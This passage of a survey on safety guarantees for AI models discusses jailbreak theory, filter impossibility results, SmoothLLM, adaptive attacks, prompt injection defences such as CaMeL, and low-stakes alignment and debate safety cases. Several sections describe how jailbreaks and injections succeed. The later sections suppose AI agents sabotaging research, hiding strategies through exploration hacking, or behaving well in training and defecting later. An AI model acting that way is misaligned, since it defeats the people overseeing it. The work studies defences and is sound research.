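The algorithms with proven running times avoid the difficult search, but only for simple rules and idealised data. Photographs do not follow a normal distribution, and even if they did, and the hidden constant in $D^{O(\log 1/\varepsilon)}$ were 1, learning a halfspace on ImageNet pictures with $\varepsilon = 1\%$ would take about $10^{24}$ steps. For linear classifiers with 100 input variables and an attacker who adapts, Yu and Blanchard's limit at the balanced setting falls below the total number of inputs only after about $10^{37}$ inputs, ignoring constants and logarithms.

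Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method with a small neural network that recognised eight handwritten letters. For each letter, the attacker took one picture that the classifier got wrong and submitted 3,000 nearly identical copies, mixed with 3,000 ordinary pictures. The simplified method trains a second model to tell the test pictures from the training pictures, and abstains on those that this model rates as very likely to come from the test set. With a suitable cut-off, the method made few errors and rarely abstained on ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, a leading method that used only the training data to learn when to abstain, misclassified the repeated pictures. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that their simplified method may be adequate for some applications, but their theorems do not cover it.

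## What can be guaranteed for language models?

Most guarantees for classifiers need a correct label to compare the output with, and many also need a set of inputs close to an ordinary one. Language models have neither, because people may disagree about whether an answer is acceptable and users can type any text. Researchers have proved some results about whether a language model, or a filter around it, can be safe on every prompt, but most are impossibility results whose assumptions often don't fit the systems developers build. The positive evidence is mainly measurements of how much effort it takes to make a model fail.

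### When any text is a legal input

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are $10^{500}$ different prompts of 100 tokens. Nobody can check them all, and they are hard to group into neighbourhoods that should get the same answer, because changing one word can make a harmless request dangerous and two prompts with no words in common can be the same request.

A guarantee also needs a definition of failure. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a defence against jailbreaks, assumes a function that returns 1 if a response is objectionable and 0 if it isn't, but acknowledges that this judgement is often subjective. In practice, researchers use human raters, another language model or a search for certain phrases, and all of these make mistakes. Several common automatic judges count a response as a jailbreak even if it only tells the user that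 the question makes no sense.

*AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such judges work. Five people rated 1,104 responses from 0 to 10 by how fully each one answered the prompt, and 15 language models were compared with the human consensus. The best model's scores differed from that consensus by 1.4 points on average. A proof that a defence keeps a judge's score low therefore doesn't guarantee that people would also rate the responses low.

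Certificates also work for language tasks that have fixed answers, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) uses a form of randomised smoothing that hides random words and takes a vote over the model's answers. The certificate holds against an attacker who replaces up to a set share of the words with any others.

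Suppose a review has 50 words, each vote uses five of them chosen at random, and the attacker replaces five words. In 58% of the votes, none of the replaced words is used, so the attacker can affect at most 42%. An answer that originally had more than about 92% of the votes therefore keeps its majority. If the attacker replaces seven words, they can affect 55% of the votes, and even a unanimous vote gives no certificate. The method also gives no guarantee against an attacker who writes the whole prompt.

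### Behaviour that training makes rare

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection that includes insults, falsehoods and dangerous instructions. Developers then train it further, often on people's ratings of its answers, to make unwanted behaviour less likely. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) that, under certain assumptions, some prompt will still bring the behaviour back.

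They treat the model $M$ as a mixture of an ill-behaved component $M_-$ and a well-behaved one $M_+$:

$$M = \alpha M_- + (1-\alpha) M_+.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight of the ill-behaved component before the model receives a prompt. The prompt then acts as evidence about which component the text comes from. Each sentence typical of $M_-$ raises the logarithm of the odds in its favour by more than $\beta$ on average, where $\beta$ measures how easy it is to tell the components apart. Wolf and colleagues prove that there is a prompt of

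$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

sentences after which the whole model behaves about as badly as $M_-$, within a tolerance $\varepsilon$. For $\beta = 5$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\alpha$ equal to one in a billion, six sentences are enough. Reducing $\alpha$ to one in a billion billion raises this only to ten.

Several common safeguards lengthen the prompt an attacker needs, but such a prompt still exists. If the developer samples 1,000 responses and returns the best, the attacker needs fewer than two extra sentences in this example. Fixed instructions at the start of every prompt increase the required length roughly in proportion to their own length. In a conversation, the model's refusals count as evidence for $M_+$, so the attacker must write more to outweigh them. Wolf and colleagues note that a limit on prompt length could in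 theory protect a model, but the limit would have to be very low in examples like this one.

The theorem applies only if the model has a component that keeps behaving badly after any prompt, such as a hostile persona that a prompt can select. $\alpha$ can therefore be zero even though ordinary language models give every possible text some probability. For example, suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful sentence whatever came before, including other harmful sentences. No prompt can raise that chance, so the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem also concerns the model alone, so it doesn't cover a system with a separate filter that refuses the prompt.

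Nobody can extract the two components from a real model, so in their experiments on Llama 2, an open-weight model, Wolf and colleagues trained a copy to show an unwanted behaviour and used it in place of $M_-$. They estimated that about three sentences would be enough to change the original model's behaviour, and the change occurred at around that length. But the behaviours tested were a personality trait and a political opinion, and the copy was distinctive because the researchers had trained it to be. The experiments support the mechanism but provide little evidence about whether dangerous behaviour forms a separate component in real models.

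Wolf and colleagues also found that $\beta$ was about five times as large after the model was trained on human feedback as before. They conjecture that such training may make a behaviour rarer but easier to single out.

### Filters that are much faster than the model

Developers often put a filter in front of a model to block dangerous prompts, and another behind it to block dangerous answers. A filter is usually a smaller model, because it has to run on every request. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved several limits on what such filters can do:

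| What the filter reads | Filters that fail | Cryptographic assumption | What else the theorem requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Any that run much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist | A specially built model |
| Prompts | Any that run in polynomial time | One-way functions exist | A specially built model that shares a secret key with the attacker |
| Prompts | Any that run in polynomial time | Public-key encryption exists | A specially built model with a public key |
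| Prompts and answers | Any efficient filter, even one slower than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist | A specially built model, and a standard of harm that the filter cannot consult |

A time-lock puzzle is quick to make, but solving it takes a set number of sequential steps. In the first result, the model can perform a computation that exceeds the filter's resources. The filter then cannot distinguish some harmful prompts from innocent ones, so it must either let them through or block innocent users too. Ball and colleagues also prove a version for filters that are allowed to rewrite prompts.

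The theorem covers only filters that are much faster than the model. If the model takes $t$ steps per token, the filter must take fewer than about $t^c$ steps, for some constant $c$ between 0 and 1. If $c$ were one half and $t$ were $10^{12}$, the filter would have to be about a million times faster than the model. When $t$ is large, the theorem does not cover a filter that is only ten times faster.

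The theorem also doesn't show that any particular model has undetectable harmful prompts. Gluch and colleagues stress that it shows only that every honest model has an altered version with such prompts. The result resembles the one on undetectable backdoors, where the trainer is malicious. Ball and colleagues concede that their model is contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones, citing a 2016 attack on the Ethereum blockchain in which thieves stole more than $60 million. This is a good reason not to rely on a weak filter around a model from an untrusted source, but a developer who trained the model honestly has less reason to worry about the theorem.

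A filter with as much computing power as the model might catch the model's failures. Gluch and colleagues object that if such a filter were trustworthy, it could be used instead of the model, and that making it trustworthy is as hard as the original problem. The first objection assumes that equal computing power would let the filter replace the model, but a filter that only answers yes or no could not write an essay or a program. The second objection is harder to answer, because a strong filter can also fail on some inputs.

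The result on answers applies when harm is hard to recognise. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. They acknowledge that if an efficient program can recognise harmful answers, that program is itself a working filter.

### Rewriting every prompt

Another kind of defence, a wrapper, rewrites each prompt before the model receives it. In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) give every prompt a danger score and call it safe if the score is below a threshold. They prove that no wrapper can have all of these properties:

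- **Continuity:** similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- **Utility preservation:** safe prompts stay exactly as they are.
- **Completeness:** every prompt scores below the threshold after rewriting.

For example, suppose prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, each number is its own danger score, and the threshold is 0.5. The wrapper must leave every number below 0.5 unchanged, including 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999. Because the wrapper is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, and 0.5 is not below the threshold.

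That failure is very mild. A wrapper that leaves numbers up to 0.5 unchanged and replaces anything larger with 0.5 satisfies the first two conditions, yet no rewritten prompt scores above the threshold. To prove that some prompts stay strictly above it, Bhatt and colleagues need a further condition. Near the boundary, the score must rise towards unsafe prompts more than $K+1$ times as steeply as it changes along the wrapper's rewrites, where $K$ is the largest factor by which the wrapper can stretch the distance between two prompts. They tested three language models and report that this condition held in the two that had any unsafe prompts.

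Text also isn't continuous, since there is nothing halfway between two words. Bhatt and colleagues therefore draw a continuous surface through a finite set of test results. Their theorem holds for every such surface, but the point where the wrapper fails may lie between real prompts, where no text exists. On actual text, a wrapper that could recognise the unsafe prompts would have no failures, because it could replace each of them with the same harmless sentence and leave every safe prompt alone. A separate theorem for finite sets shows only that a complete wrapper must give some different prompts the same rewrite, which matters little if one of them was harmful.

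A proof-checking program has confirmed the mathematics, so the doubts are about how well the assumptions fit real systems. Bhatt and colleagues exclude safety training, filters on answers, human review, and any system that may reject a prompt. Most filters developers use reject prompts, so the trilemma doesn't apply to them.

### A certificate that assumes the attack is fragile

SmoothLLM comes with a positive guarantee. Robey and colleagues noticed that one family of jailbreaks is easy to disrupt. These are suffix attacks, which add a machine-generated string of characters to a request. Without a defence, one such attack succeeded 98% of the time on one open-weight model and 51% on another. Randomly changing 10% of the characters in the string could reduce this to below 1%. The defence uses this fragility:

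1. Make $N$ copies of the prompt and randomly change a fixed share of the characters in each.
2. Run the model on every copy and judge each response as acceptable or not.
3. Return a response that agrees with the majority verdict.

The certificate assumes that the attack fails whenever at least $k$ characters of the added string change. If a random copy changes that many with probability $a$, the chance that SmoothLLM returns an acceptable response is

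$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}a^t(1-a)^{N-t}.$$

If a 240-character prompt includes an added string of 100 characters, changing 10% of the prompt alters 24 characters, on average ten of them in the string. For $k = 8$, the probability $a$ is about 86%, and ten copies give a 99.9% chance of an acceptable response.

SmoothLLM's certificate covers only attacks already known to fail when a few letters change. Randomised smoothing for images needs no such assumption about the attack. Robey and colleagues also tested an attack written in ordinary language, which keeps its meaning when a few letters change. On two of the models, SmoothLLM only halved that attack's success rate.

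Even for suffix attacks, the assumption is not quite true. In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) found that the success rate falls gradually as more characters change, and levels off above zero in their fitted curves. They therefore assume that an attack still succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$ after $k$ or more changes. In the example above, $\varepsilon = 5\%$ lowers the guarantee only from 99.9% to 99.6%.

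The guarantee weakens for sturdier attacks. If $\varepsilon$ is 50%, the guaranteed chance of an acceptable response is about 45% with ten copies and 10% with a hundred. Adding copies lowers the guarantee because the assumption allows most of them to produce a harmful response. $\varepsilon$ is also an average from tests of known attacks, so it may be wrong for a new one. Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested only two seven-billion-parameter models, and their threat model excludes attackers who adjust to the defence's responses.

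SmoothLLM also reduces performance on harmless prompts. With 5% of characters changed and 20 copies, one model's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Reš and colleagues' method, AlcaTRAz, learns where to insert characters instead of choosing at random, and it reduced performance on harmless questions less. Across 33 models and 22 types of jailbreak, it lowered the most common severity score from 10 to 2, but some responses remained highly harmful. Reš and colleagues do not claim that it withstands an attacker who knows its learned rule, and they present it as one layer of defense among several.

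### Attackers who try again

Robey and colleagues tested an attack adapted to SmoothLLM and found it no stronger than the ordinary one. As with image defences, a failed attack doesn't show that a better one would fail. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that adaptive attacks defeated 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads). Against most of these defences the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

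A test that allows only one attempt can make a model look safer than it is. Jain, Hartmann and Li had language models attack other language models in 21 scenarios (*Adaptive Adversaries*, 2026). The first attempt succeeded 0–1% of the time, but attackers that could make 15 attempts and adjust after each response succeeded in 8.3–19.0% of cases. Repetition alone could explain much of this increase, since 15 independent attempts with a 1% chance each would produce at least one success 14% of the time.

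The averages in this benchmark also hide large differences between scenarios. On average, attacks succeeded 8.3% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.1% against GPT-5.4, but in one scenario the rates were 60% for Opus 4.6 and 7% for GPT-5.4. An attacker who can choose the scenario will choose the one where the model is weakest.

### Adversarial training for language models

In "Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability" (2022), Ziegler and others tested how reliable a language system could become by training on its failures. Their system continued stories, and a classifier had to reject any continuation in which someone got hurt. With a strict threshold, the classifier reduced the rate of such continuations on ordinary stories from about 2.4% to 0.003%, close to the lowest rate the researchers could measure. They then paid people to search for failures and trained the classifier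 on those failures. The time a person needed to find a new failure rose from 20 to 44 minutes, or from 13 to 26 minutes with a tool that suggested changes. A person could therefore still find a failure in under an hour, despite the low average-case error rate.

Adversarial training needs a failing input, which may be impossible to find even if one exists. A model might misbehave only when given the prime factors of some enormous number, which no search during training could find. In 2019, Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger discussed a remedy called relaxed adversarial training. It searches for a description of a situation instead of an actual input, and an overseer judges whether the model would behave unacceptably in that situation. The overseer must understand the model well enough to predict its behaviour on an input nobody has seen.

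Latent adversarial training is a practical approximation. It searches for harmful changes to the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) and trains the model to behave well despite them. In 2024, Sheshadri and others reported that this made models more resistant to jailbreaks than an earlier form of adversarial training, with far less computation. It also helped remove planted backdoors without knowledge of their triggers. But the search covers only changes up to a chosen size, so it may miss activations that a real prompt can cause. Some of the computation may also go to activations that no prompt can cause.

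Developers also train deployed systems this way. According to *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the company's own browser agent, which reads web pages and acts on them for a user. The automated attacker found strategies that had not appeared in human testing or outside reports, and OpenAI trained the agent to resist them. The post gives no success rates from before or after this training, so it shows that the method finds new failures but not how many remain.

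### Does longer reasoning help?

Many recent language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. In "Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness" (2025), Zaremba and others at OpenAI let two such models reason for longer and found that the success rate of many kinds of attack fell towards zero, although they had not trained the models against those attacks. This is encouraging because making image classifiers robust has usually required special training and has often reduced accuracy.

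Longer reasoning helped much less when the rules about what to refuse were ambiguous, since more thought doesn't settle questions the rules leave open. Attackers could also sometimes make a model reason less, or waste its reasoning on something irrelevant.

In "Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?" (2025), Wu and others found similar gains in smaller open-weight models but questioned the underlying assumption that attackers cannot see the reasoning. When attackers could see it, longer reasoning made the models less robust. For example, if each step of reasoning has a 0.1% chance of revealing a secret, the chance that the secret appears somewhere in 1,000 steps is 63%, even if the final answer never contains it. Wu and others add that hidden reasoning can still be a weakness if the model uses tools while it reasons.

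Both papers report trends for particular attacks, and neither gives a bound that holds for all prompts.

### Measuring the effort

Testers increasingly report how long it takes to defeat a model's safeguards. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, UK AISI reported finding universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, for every system it had tested, but the effort varied greatly. For requests about biological misuse, its experts needed about 10 minutes for one model and more than 7 hours for another released six months later.

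Anthropic has also tested filters for prompts and answers, which it calls constitutional classifiers. In a two-month test in 2024, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on an early version without finding a universal jailbreak, but that version refused too many harmless requests. A later version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on ordinary traffic. In a public challenge lasting several days in early 2025, four participants got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The filters added about 24% to the computation needed to run the model, so Ball and colleagues' theorem on filters much faster than the model does not cover them.

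*OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, a 2026 article from TechRepublic, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% (one in 2,000) of direct attacks from OpenAI's automated attacker. The rates were higher when attacks arrived through tools and outside content. At the direct-attack rate, a program that made 6,000 independent attempts of the same quality would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and a better attacker would need fewer attempts to reach the same chance.

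### Can anyone solve prompt injection?

Prompt injection resembles an older attack, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form that expects ordinary data. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats the data as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that language models do not separate instructions from data. They predict the next token from all the text so far, whether it came from the developer or from a stranger's email. He concludes that there is a good chance nobody will ever properly mitigate prompt injection the way programmers can mitigate SQL injection. He adds that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

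In its post on the browser agent, OpenAI similarly considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to scams aimed at people. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which means manipulating people by deceiving them.

These are expert judgements about current technology, and neither organisation offers a proof. A future model might process instructions and data separately, but complete separation would defeat the purpose of many assistants. If a user asks an assistant to accept whatever meeting time an email proposes, the email has to influence the assistant's actions. The assistant must decide which kinds of influence are legitimate, and parameterised queries provide no way to do that.

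Both organisations therefore aim to reduce risk. David C recommends lowering the likelihood and impact of attacks, mainly through fixed limits on what the system may do, while OpenAI wants to make attacks "increasingly difficult and costly". The argument for judging safeguards by the effort an attack takes is that nearly every model fails on some prompt, so the existence of such a prompt is weak evidence about how safe the model is in use. For an attacker with limited skill or patience, seven hours of expert work is a much bigger obstacle than ten minutes. Longer attacks also give defenders more chances to notice them. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine an attack, so failed attempts to use a system's tools can reveal it early.

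But the measured effort is only the least that testers have needed so far, and a better method could reduce it. Automated attackers may also make hours of expert work a poor measure. At 100 dollars an hour, seven hours of work cost 700 dollars, which would deter most curious users but not a well-funded group. If the attackers share the jailbreak and a thousand people use it before the developer blocks it, the cost falls to 70 cents per use.

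## Can a system be safe without a worst-case guarantee on the model?

A failing input does harm only if a person or a program acts on the model's output. Developers can therefore accept that the error set $E$ is not empty and look for a guarantee about the system around the model. They can retrain the model before its errors add up, check each answer before anyone uses it, restrict what the outputs can do, or try to find the worst failures in advance. Each approach replaces the claim that the model never fails with another assumption that may also be wrong.

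### Retraining before errors add up

*Low stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. We care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. Controlling the gates of a dam is not low-stakes, but recommending films is, because a thousand bad suggestions before the next update would do little harm.

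Suppose a system makes $T$ decisions. Let $k$ be the delay before retraining, counted in decisions, and let $\rho$ be the most that a single decision can cost. This cost includes lasting damage. If one decision can destroy the dam, $\rho$ is at least the full cost of that, even if every later decision is perfect. The regret is the total loss compared with a model that always acts as its developers intend. Christiano's goal is to keep the regret to the order of

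$$\rho k\sqrt{T}.$$

The square root comes from online learning, in which a learner keeps updating as new data arrive. Small updates make the learner slow to reach good parameters, which adds extra loss proportional to $1/\eta$ for updates of size $\eta$. Large updates make it overreact to each new example, which adds about $\eta$ per decision, or $\eta T$ over $T$ decisions. The sum is smallest when $\eta = 1/\sqrt{T}$, where it equals $2\sqrt{T}$.

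Because $\sqrt{T}$ grows more slowly than $T$, the average loss per decision falls towards zero. The bound holds however far the inputs move from $P$, since the model keeps training on the inputs it receives.

Ignoring constants, the regret for $T = 10^6$, $k = 100$ and $\rho = 1$ is $100 \times 1{,}000 = 100{,}000$, or 0.1 per decision. After 100 million decisions, the average regret per decision is 0.01.

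Suppose ordinary decisions are still worth at most 1 each, so a million of them are worth at most a million, but a few rare decisions can do more damage. With $\rho = 10$, the bound is already one million, the most that all the ordinary decisions together could be worth. With $\rho = 10^6$, one decision can outweigh all the rest, and the bound is $10^{11}$, so a system could stay within it and still make the catastrophic decision on its first day.

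Safety therefore depends on the low-stakes assumption, which must also hold for the retraining itself. Christiano notes that the assumption requires AI systems to be unable to quickly corrupt the training process or seize resources from people.

Even when the stakes are low, the bound has not been proven for neural networks. Christiano points out that gradient descent has a proven regret bound only for convex losses, which have no separate valleys where training can get stuck. Neural network losses are not convex. He expects a similar bound to hold relative to the best model that training can find, and wrote in 2021 that the experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with this.

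Attackers make that expectation less reliable. In the earlier example with thresholds, the attacker made the learner wrong every time, so the learner's regret grew in proportion to $T$, not $\sqrt{T}$. KataGo was still vulnerable after nine rounds of retraining against new attacks. Nine rounds are too few to refute a claim about long-run averages, but they show how slowly a network can adapt when its opponent keeps changing its attacks.

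Retraining also corrects only the errors that the training objective penalizes. Christiano describes a world in which every big change takes thousands of small steps, so no single decision is dangerous. An AI system could still do great harm there if people did not understand the steps.

### A research agent that trains while it works

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) applies the low-stakes idea to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular use. The danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results.

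People may be unable to judge such an agent's work directly, so two AI systems debate whether an answer is right, and a model that imitates human judges decides who won. Buhl and colleagues argue that, under several assumptions, an agent trained this way errs in at most a fraction $\varepsilon'$ of cases. After deployment, the debates continue for every action the agent takes, and the developers retrain the agent on the results every $k$ steps.

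Because the trained agent still makes some errors, the regret bound gains a second term:

$$\rho k\sqrt{T} + \rho\,\varepsilon' T.$$

With $\varepsilon' = 1\%$ and the earlier numbers, the new term adds only 10,000 to the original 100,000. After 100 million decisions, both terms are one million, and after that the new one is larger. More training of the same kind cannot bring the bound on the average loss below 0.01 per decision.

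The developers keep the stakes low by running the agent in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, after which it sends out a research paper. They reset the data centre after each run and use the paper only if it passes several further debates. Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error is as harmful as possible, but argue that sabotage would take some minimum number of bad actions, $Z$, and that the agent is unlikely to make that many errors in one run.

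Suppose $Z = 10$, a run has 1,000 actions, and the agent errs in 0.1% of them, or once per run on average. If errors are independent, a run contains ten or more of them only about once in 9 million runs. But an agent that chose when to fail could make ten errors in every tenth run and none in the others, so it could sabotage 10% of the runs with the same error rate. Errors could also add up across runs. Buhl and colleagues say the argument works only if separate runs cannot coordinate, and warn that this may be hard to ensure because the same model carries out all of them.

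If a single bad action is enough, then $Z = 1$, and even with independent errors about 63% of runs contain one. This is one reason Buhl and colleagues say their argument fails in high-stakes settings. The other is that a model may behave well during training and wait for an opportunity to do serious harm, and retraining on the harmful action would come too late to prevent that harm.

They expect that the most dangerous superhuman systems will not be low-stakes. One proposal is to debate candidate actions before the system carries them out. They think this might keep the error rate from rising, but would not fully solve the problem that one error is too many. They also think the low-stakes case is useful, because early systems under careful restrictions could help with the research needed to make later ones safe.

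Buhl and colleagues do not consider the argument strong with current techniques, even for low-stakes uses. A major gap is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids certain strategies during training so that training cannot reinforce them. A debater might never use a good counterargument so that people do not learn about it, and the debates would then reward wrong answers.

### Checking each answer

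For some tasks, a short program can reject every wrong answer. Suppose a model says that the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462 is 21. It also supplies the numbers $-3$ and 7, because

$$-3 \times 1{,}071 + 7 \times 462 = 21.$$

The program checks this equation and checks that 21 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 also divides the left side, and therefore 21, so no common divisor is larger than 21. If the model answered 7, it could not supply a matching equation, because every such sum is a multiple of 21. An answer of 42 would fail the division check.

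In general, a verifier $V$ receives an input $x$ and an answer $y$, and may put questions to a prover, which tries to convince it that $y$ is correct. The verifier is sound, with soundness error $s$, if for every input, every wrong answer and every prover,

$$\Pr[V \text{ accepts } (x,y)] \le s.$$

This worst-case guarantee covers all inputs. It doesn't depend on a distribution or a perturbation set, and it holds even if the prover is a model with an undetectable backdoor. In the divisor example, $s = 0$. Other verifiers use random queries and have a small chance of accepting a wrong answer. An attacker can keep trying, but repeating the check makes success very unlikely. If $s$ is one in a million, five independent checks reduce it to $10^{-30}$.

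In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to produce such proofs along with their answers. The models had 6.3 million parameters and computed greatest common divisors of numbers up to 10,000.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
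| The same, then reinforcement learning from the verifier's decisions | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers and proofs, with intermediate steps of the calculation | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The model trained on answers alone is the most accurate, but users cannot tell which 0.2% of its answers are wrong. Users of the last model who accept only proven answers never receive a wrong one, but they get no answer 4% of the time.

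That 4% is an average over inputs from the training distribution $P$. On other inputs, the model might rarely find a proof, and an attacker could submit only inputs on which it finds none. As with abstention, the guarantee then protects the user from wrong answers but does not ensure that the user gets an answer.

### Which tasks have a checker

Amit and colleagues cite Shamir's theorem that every yes-or-no problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory has an interactive proof with an efficient verifier. Some of these problems are far too hard for any real computer to solve, so the theorem allows the prover unlimited computation.

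A trained model has limited computation, so doubly efficient interactive proofs require that an honest prover can also run in polynomial time. Such proofs exist for problems solvable in polynomial time with little memory, and for many problems that split into parts that run in parallel. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) proposes them as a route to AI safety. The paper also describes interactive arguments, which are sound only against provers that run in polynomial time, so their guarantee again depends on the attacker's computing power.

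All of these results require an exact definition of a correct answer. Mathematics has one, so programs such as Lean can check a formal proof no matter who or what wrote it. But nobody has an exact definition of a good translation, a harmless reply or a tumour on a scan.

People can write a specification for a computer program, but it may leave something out. Suppose a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it, and a proof checker will correctly accept a proof of this. A program that sorts correctly could also send the user's data to a stranger, unless the specification forbids that too. If the checking method is sound, the remaining risks are that the specification omits something people care about or that the checker's own code has a bug.

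Where there is no specification, a person or another model can act as the verifier, but neither is sound in the sense above. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) contrasts the verifier in the classical theory, which carries out every check exactly, with a person reviewing a model's answer, who may make mistakes. An attacker can search for arguments that mislead the reviewer, just as an attacker can search for inputs that mislead a classifier. A trained verifier also has its own error set.

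### Limiting what a wrong output can do

Suppose a model chooses the dose for a drug pump, and a few lines of ordinary code replace any dose above 10 units with 10. No input to the model can then make the pump deliver more than 10 units at a time. This guarantee needs no analysis of the model, but it rules out only doses above 10 units. Ten units might still be dangerous for a child, and a patient who needs 12 will get only 10.

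UK AISI lists a general version of this among its open questions, asking whether theory can bound the largest harm a system's mistakes could cause, given assumptions about the adversary's power. For a pump, a limit on one number can prevent much of the harm. An assistant that reads email, opens files and sends messages can do harm in many more ways, and prompt injection lets strangers influence what it does.

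CaMeL, which Debenedetti and others presented in "Defeating Prompt Injections by Design" (2025), limits such an assistant by separating the user's instructions from everything else it reads. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the name of the document. An ordinary assistant reads the notes and then decides what to do, so an instruction hidden in the notes could change its plan. CaMeL divides the work:

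1. One language model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that opens the notes, extracts an address and a document name, fetches the document and sends it.
2. A second language model reads the notes and extracts the two values. It cannot use any tools.
3. An interpreter made of ordinary code runs the program. It records where each value came from and who may see it, and checks these records against a security policy before every use of a tool.

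Text in the notes can change a value in the program but cannot add a step, because the program exists before any model reads the notes. If someone has replaced Bob's address with their own, the program will try to send the document there. A policy can stop this by allowing documents to go only to people who already have access to them, and having the system ask the user about anyone else.

The security claim holds even if an attacker completely fools the second model, because the interpreter enforces the policy whatever that model outputs. This differs from training a model to ignore injected instructions, which only makes a successful attack less likely. CaMeL also partly answers the objection that strict separation would make assistants useless. An email can still propose a meeting time, because the time enters the program as a value, but the email cannot give the assistant further instructions.

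On AgentDojo, a set of realistic tasks for assistants with tools, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with these protections, compared with 84% for an assistant without them. It also used nearly three times as many tokens. Some tasks do not fit the design. For example, if a user asks the assistant to do whatever an email says, the model that writes the program cannot specify the steps because it has no access to the email.

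Much of the risk now depends on the policies, which someone has to write. A policy that is too loose permits harmful actions, while one that is too strict makes the system ask for permission so often that the user approves everything without reading it. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that a permitted output is true. A hotel review could mislead the second model into reporting that a terrible hotel has excellent ratings, and the assistant would pass this on without violating any policy. Private information can also leak indirectly, for example through the number of times a program uses a tool.

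### Estimating failures too rare to sample

If developers cannot remove or contain every failure, they might at least measure how likely the worst ones are. Random testing cannot do this when the failures are very rare. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two ways to improve on random testing.

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different source that produces failures more often, and corrects for the difference. Suppose a failing input appears once in a million draws from the original source and once in ten draws from the new one. Each appearance counts as $10^{-5}$ of a failure. In 1,000 draws from the new source, the input appears about 100 times, so the estimate is $100 \times 10^{-5} / 1{,}000 = 10^{-6}$, the correct value.

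Activation extrapolation estimates the probability of failure from the model's internal activations, without finding an input on which the model fails. Suppose the model fails when two internal quantities are both high, each is high for one input in a thousand, and they vary independently. Among 10,000 ordinary inputs, each quantity is high about ten times, but there is only a 1% chance that both are high on the same input. Combining every value of one with every value of the other gives 100 million artificial pairs. Both are high in about 100 of these, so the estimated probability of failure is one in a million. This estimate can be badly wrong if the two quantities are not independent.

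Wu and Hilton tested these methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. They counted it as a failure when the model predicted one particular token, which had a true probability between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times, and they ran it 4.3 billion times to find the true probabilities. Both kinds of method beat random sampling, and importance sampling did best.

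Importance sampling has to find failing inputs, so it struggles in the same cases as adversarial training. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled 256-bit summary of its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen hash, but the probability is easy to estimate at about $2^{-256}$ because the output behaves like a random number. They hope that extrapolation can eventually estimate the probability of harmful behaviour without finding an example of it. Developers could then train a model to lower the estimated probability of a failure that no search can find.

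Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that searches over inputs often estimate the probability of the rarest events as exactly zero, while Wu and Hilton's main extrapolation method tends to overestimate it. Parulekar and Liu's own method searches the model's internal activations in stages. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it was more accurate in two of the three models and nearly tied in the third. When underestimates counted as much worse, the extrapolation method could score better. Its bias toward overestimates might suit an audit for catastrophic risks, but would cause many false alarms elsewhere.

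All of this work concerns small models and single tokens, whereas harmful behaviour in a real system would usually involve a long series of outputs. The inputs in Wu and Hilton's tests were also artificial, with each token drawn independently of the others.

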